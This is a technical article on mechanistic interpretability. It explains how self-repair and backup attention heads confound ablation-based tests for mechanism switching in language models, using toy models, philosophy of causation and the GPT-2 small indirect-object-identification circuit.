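# Self-repair and backup components as confounds for detecting mechanism switching in language models

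## What a mechanism switch is and how ablation is used to look for one

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs, including which parts contribute on a given input and what each one does. A language model, the kind of network that predicts the next word of a text, may give the same sort of answer to two differently worded prompts through different internal routes. Researchers who suspect this often remove one part of the network under each wording and compare the damage. But when a part is removed, later parts sometimes change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The damage therefore depends on how the model runs without the part as well as how it ran before, and a difference between the two prompts can come from either.

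### A transformer and a test sentence

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all layers communicate. No layer overwrites the sum, though a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution by adding its negative.

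Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons), which processes each token position separately. For example, an attention head at the last word of a sentence assigns weights to the words before it, collects information mostly from the heavily weighted ones, and adds the result to the stream at the last word. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied more closely than most, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

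After the last layer, the model rescales the summed vector to a standard size, a step called final normalisation. It then multiplies the result by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next token.

The running example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small works. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences,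 GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because the model exponentiates logits to get probabilities, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only makes names in general more likely, leaves the difference unchanged.

Since every component adds to the same stream, the logit difference splits into one share per component. Write cᵢ for the vector that component i adds at the last token, w(Mary) and w(John) for the vectors against which the model scores the two names, and σ for the scale by which the final normalisation divides. Then, leaving constants aside:

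logit difference = Σᵢ cᵢ · (w(Mary) − w(John)) / σ

Each term is what one component adds to the answer by itself. The terms are comparable only while σ stays the same, and removing a component can change σ.

### What would count as a switch

A mechanism switch occurs when an unaltered model uses different components or computations to produce the same behaviour on two kinds of input. The model must be unaltered because one that uses a certain head for the IOI task when intact, and a different head once the first is removed, has a single mechanism and a backup. A model that uses different parts for two different tasks has not switched either, because the behaviour has to be the same.

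Three things can vary between contexts: which components act, what a component does, and how strongly it acts.

The evidence suggests that a model uses partly overlapping components for different versions of the same task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that state a task as an instruction with prompts that show examples of it, for tasks such as naming a country's capital. On average, 73% of the heads tied to a given task were the same for both prompt styles. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied whole circuits, which are sets of components and connections that researchers claim produce a behaviour. They built 32 variants of four standard tasks, including IOI, found a circuit for each variant, and tested whether it also accounted for the same model's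 answers on another variant of the same task. Of 136 pairs across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither direction for 7.

That may be less switching than it appears, because a one-way transfer is ambiguous. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the two mechanisms may merely overlap, or that one may contain the other. Their score also comes from running the model with everything ablated except the circuit, which is about 5% of the model's connections. The score is therefore evidence about a heavily altered network, and any conclusion about the intact one needs further argument.

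A component's role can change while the list of active components stays the same. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports this for IOI sentences in four languages, where the circuits combine shared mechanisms with signals specific to each language. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) demonstrate it in a more controlled setting in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. They gave models a list of facts about which arrows were present between points A, B and C in a small graph, and varied only the question. In two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they then kept the written question the same and added a vector to the activations at an early layer. The same later heads now responded to a different fact. This is not a mechanism switch by the definition above, because two questions are two tasks, but it shows that a matching list of heads cannot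 rule one out.

A change in strength is the least interesting of the three and the easiest to mistake for the others. In a smaller model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, Mohapatra and Bassett perturbed one head and measured the response of a later one. The response was more than twice as large when the question was whether an arrow ran directly from A to C as when it was whether a path led there through B (0.0238 against 0.0107 in their standardised units). A head that does the same thing half as strongly in another context is not part of a switch, unless its effect weakens to nothing and another component takes over. Ablation gives only one number per context. If removing a head reduces performance by 2.0 in one context and 1.0 in another, we cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the head's strength or its function changed.

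### Ways of altering a component

Ablating a component, or knocking it out, means replacing its output with something that lacks the information it normally carries. For example, ablating a head that copies "Mary" to the end of the IOI sentence would remove the information about that name from the head's output.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant, which zero ablation removes.

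Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, like "Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave…", so that the output still suits a position where a name comes next but no longer favours "Mary".

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, usually one drawn at random. A single draw can push the model toward a particular wrong answer, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues averaged the effects of 15 draws for each ablation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

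Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested published circuits and found that small changes in the ablation method changed their faithfulness scores a great deal. Mean and resample ablation remove what varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. Comparing two contexts therefore requires a replacement that removes the same information in both. Otherwise, the comparison is flawed even without self-repair.

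An interchange intervention, also known as patching, uses the same operation, but the experimenter chooses the second input for a purpose. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", saves the head's output, and inserts it into the run where John gives the drink. If the model now leans toward "John", the head's output carried information about which name to give. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. For "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with the language.

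Freezing holds a component's output at its value from the unaltered run while something else is ablated. For example, a researcher might ablate the copying head and freeze every head after it, so that their outputs can't change in response.

### Direct and total effect

A component's importance can be measured by its direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the output by itself, with all later components held fixed. The total effect is the change in the output when the component is altered and everything after it can respond. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes one way to measure a head's direct effect, which is to subtract the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the run and add the ablated output in its place, when no later components remain to respond.

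In a made-up model with a logit difference of 3.5, head A contributes 2.0, a later head B contributes 0.5, and the remaining components contribute 1.0.

| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered run | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| A ablated, the rest frozen | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A ablated, the rest free to respond | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The direct effect of removing A is a drop of 2.0, measured with the rest of the model frozen. The total effect is a drop of only 0.8, measured when B can change in response. The difference of 1.2 is self-repair. Someone who saw only the total effect would rank A as a minor component, although it supplied more than half of the answer in the intact model.

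Ablating a component can also have a larger effect than its direct effect. In the IOI task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and later heads use that information to avoid copying "John". A detecting head may add almost nothing to either name's logit, so its direct effect is close to zero, but ablating it still makes the model's answer worse. McGrath and colleagues had expected to see this pattern generally, since ablating a layer should remove its own contribution and possibly disrupt later layers. In most layers of their model, however, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect.

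Removing A changes the length of the summed vector, which changes σ in the final normalisation and therefore every other component's share. Measuring A's direct effect alone requires freezing σ along with everything else.

### The test with two contexts

The usual way to look for a switch is to take a component A that matters in context 1, ablate it in contexts 1 and 2 separately, and compare how much performance drops in each. A large drop in context 1 and a small one in context 2 is taken as a sign that the model does not use A in context 2 and must be getting the answer some other way. This relies on the same intuition as all ablation, which Miller and colleagues describe as the expectation that deleting parts of a model should hurt performance on a task if those parts matter for it and leave performance unchanged if they don't.

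*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses a design of this kind. For each question, the procedure selects heads by patching, then zero-ablates them both while the model handles the question as a direct equation and while it answers without writing out its reasoning. In each condition, ablating an equal number of randomly chosen heads serves as a control. This rules out the possibility that removing any handful of heads would do as much harm, but it doesn't test whether the remaining heads changed their output in response to the removal.

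And that is what the inference turns on. Call A's direct effect in a given context d, and call r the amount by which later components' contributions rise when A goes. The measured loss is then d − r, and the difference between the two contexts is

loss₁ − loss₂ = (d₁ − d₂) − (r₁ − r₂)

The experimenter wants to know the first bracket, which describes the unaltered model, but the experiment measures the whole right-hand side. The two agree if the other components' contributions don't change, so that r is zero in both contexts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) state the condition for a single head, which is that if no later component depends on its output, the change in the logit equals the change in the head's direct effect. They add that the two are rarely equal in practice. If r is not zero but is the same in both contexts, the comparison is still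 valid, but it doesn't support the conclusion people usually want from it, because a loss near zero in context 2 could still mean that A contributed a lot and later components replaced nearly all of it.

For a component early in the network, the assumption needs rewording, because most of its effect runs through later components, whose contributions are supposed to fall when it is ablated. The test then requires those contributions to fall by as much as they depended on the early component in the intact run, with nothing else compensating. Heimersheim and Nanda give a simple example of how this fails. Component C switches on if either A or B is on, and on this input both are. Ablating either one leaves C on because the other is still on, so each looks unused when ablated alone.

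Researchers have named some of the ways r departs from zero. A backup head is an attention head that contributes little to a behaviour until another head is ablated, and the hydra effect is self-repair between whole attention layers. McGrath and colleagues therefore caution against taking a weak ablation effect to mean that a component is unimportant. Researchers have to measure, for each model, how far r departs from zero and whether it departs further in one context than in another. The cases below test the assumption, beginning with models small enough to write down in full.

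## Three constructed models: a false switch, a real switch and a hidden switch

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, suggests building toy models in which one component backs up another by design, and using them to develop methods for finding such components. The three models below have two or three heads each. Each head writes a single number, the output is the sum of those numbers, and the correct output is always 2. Ablating a head sets its number to 0.

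### Two models with the same ablation result

Model R has no switch. Head A writes 2 in both contexts. A later head, B, reads what A wrote and writes max(0, s − A), where s is 0 in context 1 and 2 in context 2. With A intact, B writes max(0, 0 − 2) = 0 in context 1 and max(0, 2 − 2) = 0 in context 2, so A supplies the whole answer in both. If we ablate A, the output falls to 0 in context 1, where B still writes 0, but stays at 2 in context 2, where B now writes max(0, 2 − 0) = 2.

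Model S does switch. In context 1, head A writes 2 and head B writes 0. In context 2, A writes 0 and B writes 2. Neither head reads the other's output. Ablating A removes the answer in context 1 but changes nothing in context 2, because A already writes 0 there.

| Run | R, context 1 | R, context 2 | S, context 1 | S, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (A + B) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
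| A ablated | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| B ablated | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A ablated, B frozen | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

In both models, the output after ablating A is 0 in context 1 and 2 in context 2. In context 2, the direct effect d and the repair r are both 2 in Model R and both 0 in Model S, so the loss, d − r, is zero in both models. Someone who ran only this test on Model R would wrongly report a switch.

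The other rows of the table distinguish the models in context 2. A's direct effect in the unaltered run is 2 in Model R and 0 in Model S. Ablating B alone removes the entire answer in Model S but has no effect on the answer in Model R. Ablating A with B frozen at its unaltered value gives 0 in Model R, because B stays at 0, and 2 in Model S, because B stays at 2.

The direct effect is the simplest of these to interpret because it describes an intact network. But it works here only because A writes straight to the output. If A instead passed its 2 to a relay head that wrote the answer, A's direct effect would be 0 in both models. Freezing B would still distinguish the models, as long as the relay could respond to A's removal. If the experimenter froze the relay too, it would keep writing 2 after A was removed, and A would look unused in Model R. So the experimenter has to know which later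 heads are backups and which are relays.

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. In Model R, A writes 2 in both contexts, so a mean ablation over the two contexts would replace 2 with 2 and leave the model unchanged. Zero is the right replacement here because a head that writes 0 adds nothing to the answer. Real components rarely have such an obvious neutral value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in pre-trained language models where zero ablation and resample ablation give completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

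### A switch that no single ablation finds

Model H has the opposite problem. A writes 2 in context 1 and 0 in context 2, and B does the reverse. A third head, C, comes after both and writes max(0, 2 − A − B), which is whatever the other two leave missing. In the unaltered runs nothing is missing, so C writes 0. With three heads there are eight possible sets to remove:

| Heads removed | Output, context 1 | Output, context 2 |
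|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 0 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Removing any one head leaves the output at 2, so a researcher who ablated heads one at a time would conclude that none of them matters and that the contexts don't differ. Removing A and C together exposes the switch, because Model H without C is the same as Model S.

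Model S and Model R still can't be told apart, because an output of 0 and then 2 could mean that B supplied the answer in context 2 all along, or that B began to supply it only when the others were removed. Removing B and C distinguishes the two models. The output in context 2 falls to 0, so A was writing nothing there. A comes before B and C, and removing a later head can't change what an earlier one writes.

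Testing every subset is feasible for three heads, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests every subset, but only within the group of neurons it studies. Mueller suggests greedy search as a reasonable compromise. This method builds a set one component at a time, keeping the best addition at each step. On Model H, a greedy search that begins with single ablations has no basis for its first choice, since all three heads score zero.

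The unaltered runs show this switch: A contributes 2 in the first run and 0 in the second, while B contributes 0 and then 2. They don't reveal C's role, because C writes 0 in both runs, as a head with no part in the task would. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such components by removing a primary circuit and checking which weak components become important. Overlooking C doesn't affect a claim about what the intact model does, but interpreting the ablation results requires knowing about it.

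### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long worked on cases like these. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred given C and would not have occurred without it. The second condition is often called the but-for test, and an ablation applies it to a component. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that it is hard to see how something that passes the test could fail to be a cause. The test's weakness is that it misses some causes.

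The but-for test fails in two kinds of case. In a standard example of both, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same time and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined, because two sufficient causes both operate. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. In both versions the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw does not count as a cause under the but-for test.

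*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has an example of preemption that is closer to a neural network. A lender rejects Alice because she is a woman, so it never runs the credit check she would have failed. Her bad credit would have been enough to get her rejected, but her gender kept it from having any effect. In context 2 of Model R, A preempts B in the same way, because the 2 that A writes as the answer also keeps B at zero. In Model H, A preempts C in context 1 and B preempts C in context 2. None of the three models contains overdetermination, which would require A and B to both write 2 in the same run, into something that capped the total at 2.

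Freezing Billy's rock at what it actually did gives different results in the two cases. If we hold fixed that his rock never hits, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause again. In the overdetermined version, Billy's rock does hit, so if we hold that fixed, the bottle breaks even when Suzy doesn't throw. We then have to remove both throws to find the causes.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern built this idea into a definition of causation, which Dyrkolbotn sets out. Roughly, X is a cause of an outcome if we can hold some other variables at their actual values and then change the outcome by changing X. The variables held fixed are called witnesses. X may be a set, as long as no smaller set would do, so the definition also covers the overdetermined bottle. In context 2 of Model R, A counts as a cause, with B as the witness. In context 2 of Model S, ablating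 A replaces 0 with 0, so A is not a cause whichever variables we hold fixed. The definition therefore gives the answer needed to assess a claim about switching, and the freezing test in the first table applies it directly.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, carry witnesses over to real language models. They start from the loss in logit difference when a set of components M takes the values it would have on a second prompt, and pin a set of later components W to their values on the original prompt:

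effect of M, given W = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

Here a is the original prompt, a′ is the second prompt and Y is the logit difference. Since researchers rarely know which components to pin, the method averages over many choices of W. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the main heads that copy the name to the output scored 0.14 without witnesses, and their backups scored 0.74. With witnesses, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The ranking reversed, as expected if self-repair had been hiding the main heads' effect. The backups' score of 0.74 also shows that they are not pure backups like B in Model R, since ablating B alone has no effect. Because the scores with witnesses average over many sets of interventions, they don't measure what each group contributed to the unaltered run.

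Mueller argues that interpretability inherits the weakness of the but-for test, so methods that ablate components one at a time systematically miss redundant causes. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the omissions will be numerous and biased toward those kinds. He classes backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push toward the same output, their effects usually add up, in which case ablating any one of them does measurable damage.

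Mueller is too optimistic about preemption when repair is complete. He writes that a simple ablation would discover the primary cause, and that only the backup would stay hidden until the primary was gone. That is true when repair is partial, as in the earlier made-up model, where ablating a head that contributed 2.0 still caused a drop of 0.8. When repair is complete, as in context 2 of Model R, ablating A or B alone causes no drop, so the test finds neither. Partial repair can have the same result in practice because, as Mueller points out, researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, they would leave the head that contributed 2.0 out of the circuit.

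Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees that an ablation that does no damage doesn't prove that a component had no role. His remedy is to run the model repeatedly on the same input, ablating a different candidate each time. He says that if the behaviour survives every ablation, it was overdetermined. Model H is a counterexample, because in context 1 its output survives the loss of any one of A, B and C, although A supplied the entire answer and the other two wrote nothing.

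Overdetermination can produce a false switch in another way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits in terms of logic gates. In these terms, Heimersheim and Nanda's component that either of two inputs can switch on is an OR gate. Restoring inputs one at a time in a corrupted run can recover the whole gate, since either input brings the behaviour back, but replacing them one at a time with their values from a corrupted prompt cannot. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases with this gap, in which patching in any single component is sufficient and ablating any single component does no harm.

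The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one input from each OR gate. Such a circuit will fail the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues, under which the circuit and the model should behave alike after any knockout. Suppose a model uses both inputs in both contexts, and a researcher searches for a minimal circuit in each. The search may keep one input in context 1 and the other in context 2, so the two circuits would differ even though the model worked the same way in both. Chen and colleagues note that incomplete methods return different circuits from one run to the next, so a comparison between contexts should include repeated searches within one context.

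### Does self-repair violate modularity?

Ablation experiments rest on the interventionist view that causes are things we could manipulate to change their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the ideal manipulation as "surgical", meaning that it alters the effect only through the supposed cause. Giving patients a useless drug fails this condition if they recover because of a placebo effect. Ablating A in Model R meets it, because B changes only as a result of the change in A. The finding that ablating A does not impair the model in context 2 therefore correctly describes the effect of ablating A.

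Interventionists often also require modularity, meaning that we can change how one variable is determined without changing the rules for the others. The formal models that Dyrkolbotn uses have this property by definition, because an intervention replaces the target's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that only some causal systems are modular.

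Self-repair can look like a violation of the assumption that ablation leaves the rules for the rest of the network unchanged. McGrath and colleagues write that when one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later one "appears to take over its function", which suggests that the later layer's own function has changed. If ablation did change the rules, an ablated model would be poor evidence about the original, however careful the analysis.

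In Model R, however, B writes max(0, s − A) both before and after the ablation, and only the value of A changes. The same holds for a real transformer, because its weights don't change while it processes a prompt. A head may attend to different words after an ablation, but it still computes its attention from the residual stream by the same fixed procedure. A real violation would require B to change when an experimenter overwrote A's value of 2 with another 2. A network with fixed weights can't do that, apart from numerical noise.

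Interpretability researchers also use "modularity" in another sense. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) reports "low modularity" in language models, meaning that an individual head's role in a task depends on which other heads are active. Model R has low modularity in this sense but is fully modular in the interventionist sense.

What fails is an assumption made by the analyst. Someone who watches Model R in context 2 sees A write 2 and B write 0, and may treat B's contribution as a fixed number:

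assumed: output = A + 0
actual: output = A + max(0, 2 − A)

The two equations agree when A is 2, the only value A takes in the unaltered model. At A = 0, the assumed equation gives 0 and the actual one gives 2. If we halve A's output to 1, B writes 1 and the total is still 2. B also depends on A in the unaltered model, but we can't observe this there because A never varies.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a similar case about GPT-2 small. They argue that what looks like repair is a sensitivity already present before any ablation, and that it follows a straight line:

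response of unit r = ownᵣ + γᵣ × λ

Here λ is the size of the intervention, and the slope γᵣ is a fixed property of the unit. In Model R, if λ is the amount removed from A, B has a slope of 0 in context 1 and 1 in context 2. Of the ten heads in the IOI circuit that the intervention could reach, seven followed the linear law, and all seven counteracted the change. The other three didn't follow it, so the law doesn't describe every head even in this circuit. The argument about modularity doesn't depend on linearity, because a head with a curved or irregular response still computes a fixed function of its input.

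### Is a backup a different mechanism?

Whether Model R uses a different mechanism when A is ablated in context 2 depends on what counts as a mechanism. If a mechanism is the set of components that supply the answer in a given run, the ablated run does use a different one. This is still not a mechanism switch, which requires a difference between contexts in the intact network. If a mechanism is the full set of functions that the network computes, including B's dependence on A, the intact and ablated runs use the same one.

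The two contexts of Model R still differ, since s is 0 in one and 2 in the other. The network would survive the loss of A in context 2 but not in context 1, and ablating A is a good way to discover that. *Conditional Co-Ablation* argues that an explanation of a self-repairing model should include how responsibility shifts when its main circuit is disrupted. On that view the two contexts deserve different descriptions, which is reasonable if the goal is to predict what will happen when parts of a model are removed or edited. But Model R is still not a case of switching, because A produces the answer in both contexts and B adds nothing in either.

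*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) acknowledges that its own method has the same limit and may bring out mechanisms the model was not previously using, especially where several routes lead to the same conclusion. So a researcher who ablates A and gets 0 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 has shown that the model can produce the answer without A in context 2. To show that the intact model does so, the researcher needs further evidence, such as A's contribution to the unaltered run or the effect of ablating A with B frozen.

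## Backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues first observed self-repair in language models in 2022, while tracing the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences in the IOI task. To check that they hadn't missed any, they knocked out the three heads that copy the right name to the output, but the model's preference for that name barely fell.

### The circuit

The circuit in the 2022 text has 26 heads in seven classes, but Wang and colleagues count 28 heads in the abstract of the 2023 conference version. Researchers number a head by its layer and its place in that layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The table shows what each class does with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

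| Class | Heads | Acts at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Copy information about the word before, "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
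| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and write against it |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Replace the name movers after a knockout |

The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend back to the first one, while the induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where a previous token head has already copied "John". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then carry the information that "John" is repeated to the last word, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers copy whatever they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

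Wang and colleagues tested the middle step by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. These heads turned out to carry two signals, one for where the first "John" stands and one for which name it is. The results came close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when it points to the other name. The name signal counts as 0 when it carries an unrelated name. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

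They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, an interchange intervention that changes a head's output along chosen routes only. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they reran the IOI sentence with one head set to its value from the copy and all other heads frozen. They measured the head's direct effect as the resulting change in the logit difference. This measure is slightly looser than the definition given earlier, because the MLP layers and the normalisation can still respond.

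Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name movers, which on average put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens in its output. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

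### The knockout and the eight heads

Every class of heads contains several that do much the same thing, so there could have been more name movers than the three that path patching found. Wang and colleagues therefore mean-ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured a change of 0.28 from a baseline of 2.57, or about 11%, which is still small.

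Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the model after the knockout. Heads that had previously contributed slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers wrote less against the right name, and head 10.7 began to favour it. They selected the eight heads that now had a positive effect above a 2% threshold and belonged to no other class. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

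This procedure selects heads by how much they contribute after the knockout, not by how much the knockout changed them. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs together, so no head can respond to the removal of another in its own layer or a later one. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so the knockout cannot change their outputs. Their measured effects can still change, because the final normalisation and the later MLP layers change. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 come after all three.

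Rushing and Nanda say the name movers are in earlier layers than the backups, but this is not true of backup heads 9.0 and 9.7. These two therefore can't be backups in the sense of heads that start to contribute when another head is knocked out. Some S-inhibition heads also had a positive direct effect after the knockout, but they are in layers 7 and 8, so they could not have responded to it either. Wang and colleagues left them off the list of backups because they already belonged to another class.

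### Whether the backups form one mechanism

The eight heads also behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers. Two (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both, so they add roughly nothing to the logit difference. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and favours that name, which lowers the logit difference. It is on the list because it favours "Mary" after the knockout, so its contribution must have changed direction.

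The paper is inconsistent about the eighth head, 9.7. In the main text, Wang and colleagues describe it as copying the second "John", but in an appendix they write that it attends to that word and "writes negatively". The appendix version fits better with the head's place on the list. Since 9.7 can't respond to the knockout, there must be another reason it scores well afterwards, and a head that always writes against "John" would raise the logit difference with or without the name movers.

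The eight heads share only a positive effect in a damaged model, which is too little to call them one mechanism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the differences thoroughly. The four that resemble name movers are the most plausible group, but three of them can respond to the knockout and 9.0 can't.

Many heads can copy names, so having this ability doesn't show that a head uses it on a given prompt. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads from their weights, without running any prompts. In GPT-2 small, the method identifies all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. In GPT-2 medium, it finds 31 name-copying heads besides the ones that earlier circuit studies had identified.

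Rushing and Nanda make the same distinction for the backup heads, which they think can move names but don't do so in the IOI task. They suggest that ablating the name movers leaves in place a signal that a name should be moved, and that the backup heads then read this signal and move the name.

### Copy suppression

Part of the repair doesn't require any head to start supplying the name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied negative name mover 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses copying. When earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything 10.7 does except this suppression, 76.9% of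 the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

In an IOI sentence, the right answer repeats an earlier word. The name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and push it down, though not by enough to change the model's top choice. Once the name movers are removed, these negative heads have no strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing only the input the negative heads receive from the name movers, using values from sentences with unrelated names. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a gap of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

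Suppose, for illustration, that the name movers contribute 3.0 to the logit difference, the negative heads −1.0 and everything else 1.5, for a total of 3.5. If removing the name movers shrinks the negative heads' contribution to −0.1, the total becomes 1.4. The logit difference falls by 2.1 instead of 3.0, even though no component makes any new positive contribution to "Mary".

To measure how much of the real repair works this way, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution before the name movers' removal, x, with its contribution afterwards, y:

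share of repair due to head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

The sum covers all components after the name movers, including any whose contribution fell, so the result is a share of the net change. The two negative heads together account for 39%.

When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both shifts. Both reversals raise the logit difference, because the negative heads lower the logit for "Mary" and the backup heads raise it. McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the model's weights by calculating, for 141 names, how a name mover's output affects where each later head attends.

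The backup heads and the negative heads also seem to respond to different parts of the name movers' output. One direction in that output directly raises the logit for "Mary". Removing this direction from what the later heads read made little difference to most of the backups, so they must depend on something else in the output, which McDougall and colleagues could not identify. The "Mary" direction explains part of the negative heads' response, but not all of it. The 2022 knockout therefore revealed at least two kinds of repair, with different triggers.

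Copy suppression requires the predicted word to appear earlier in the prompt, so the self-repair it produces depends on context. An IOI sentence contains the answer, but "The Colosseum is in" does not contain "Rome", so a copy-suppressing head has no earlier occurrence to attend to. An experimenter who ablates a component that promotes the answer in both kinds of prompt should expect this form of repair only in the IOI prompt.

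### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues speculated that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step. A model trained this way has to predict well with parts missing, so training might favour heads that can replace one another. The researchers called for more work on the cause of the effect.

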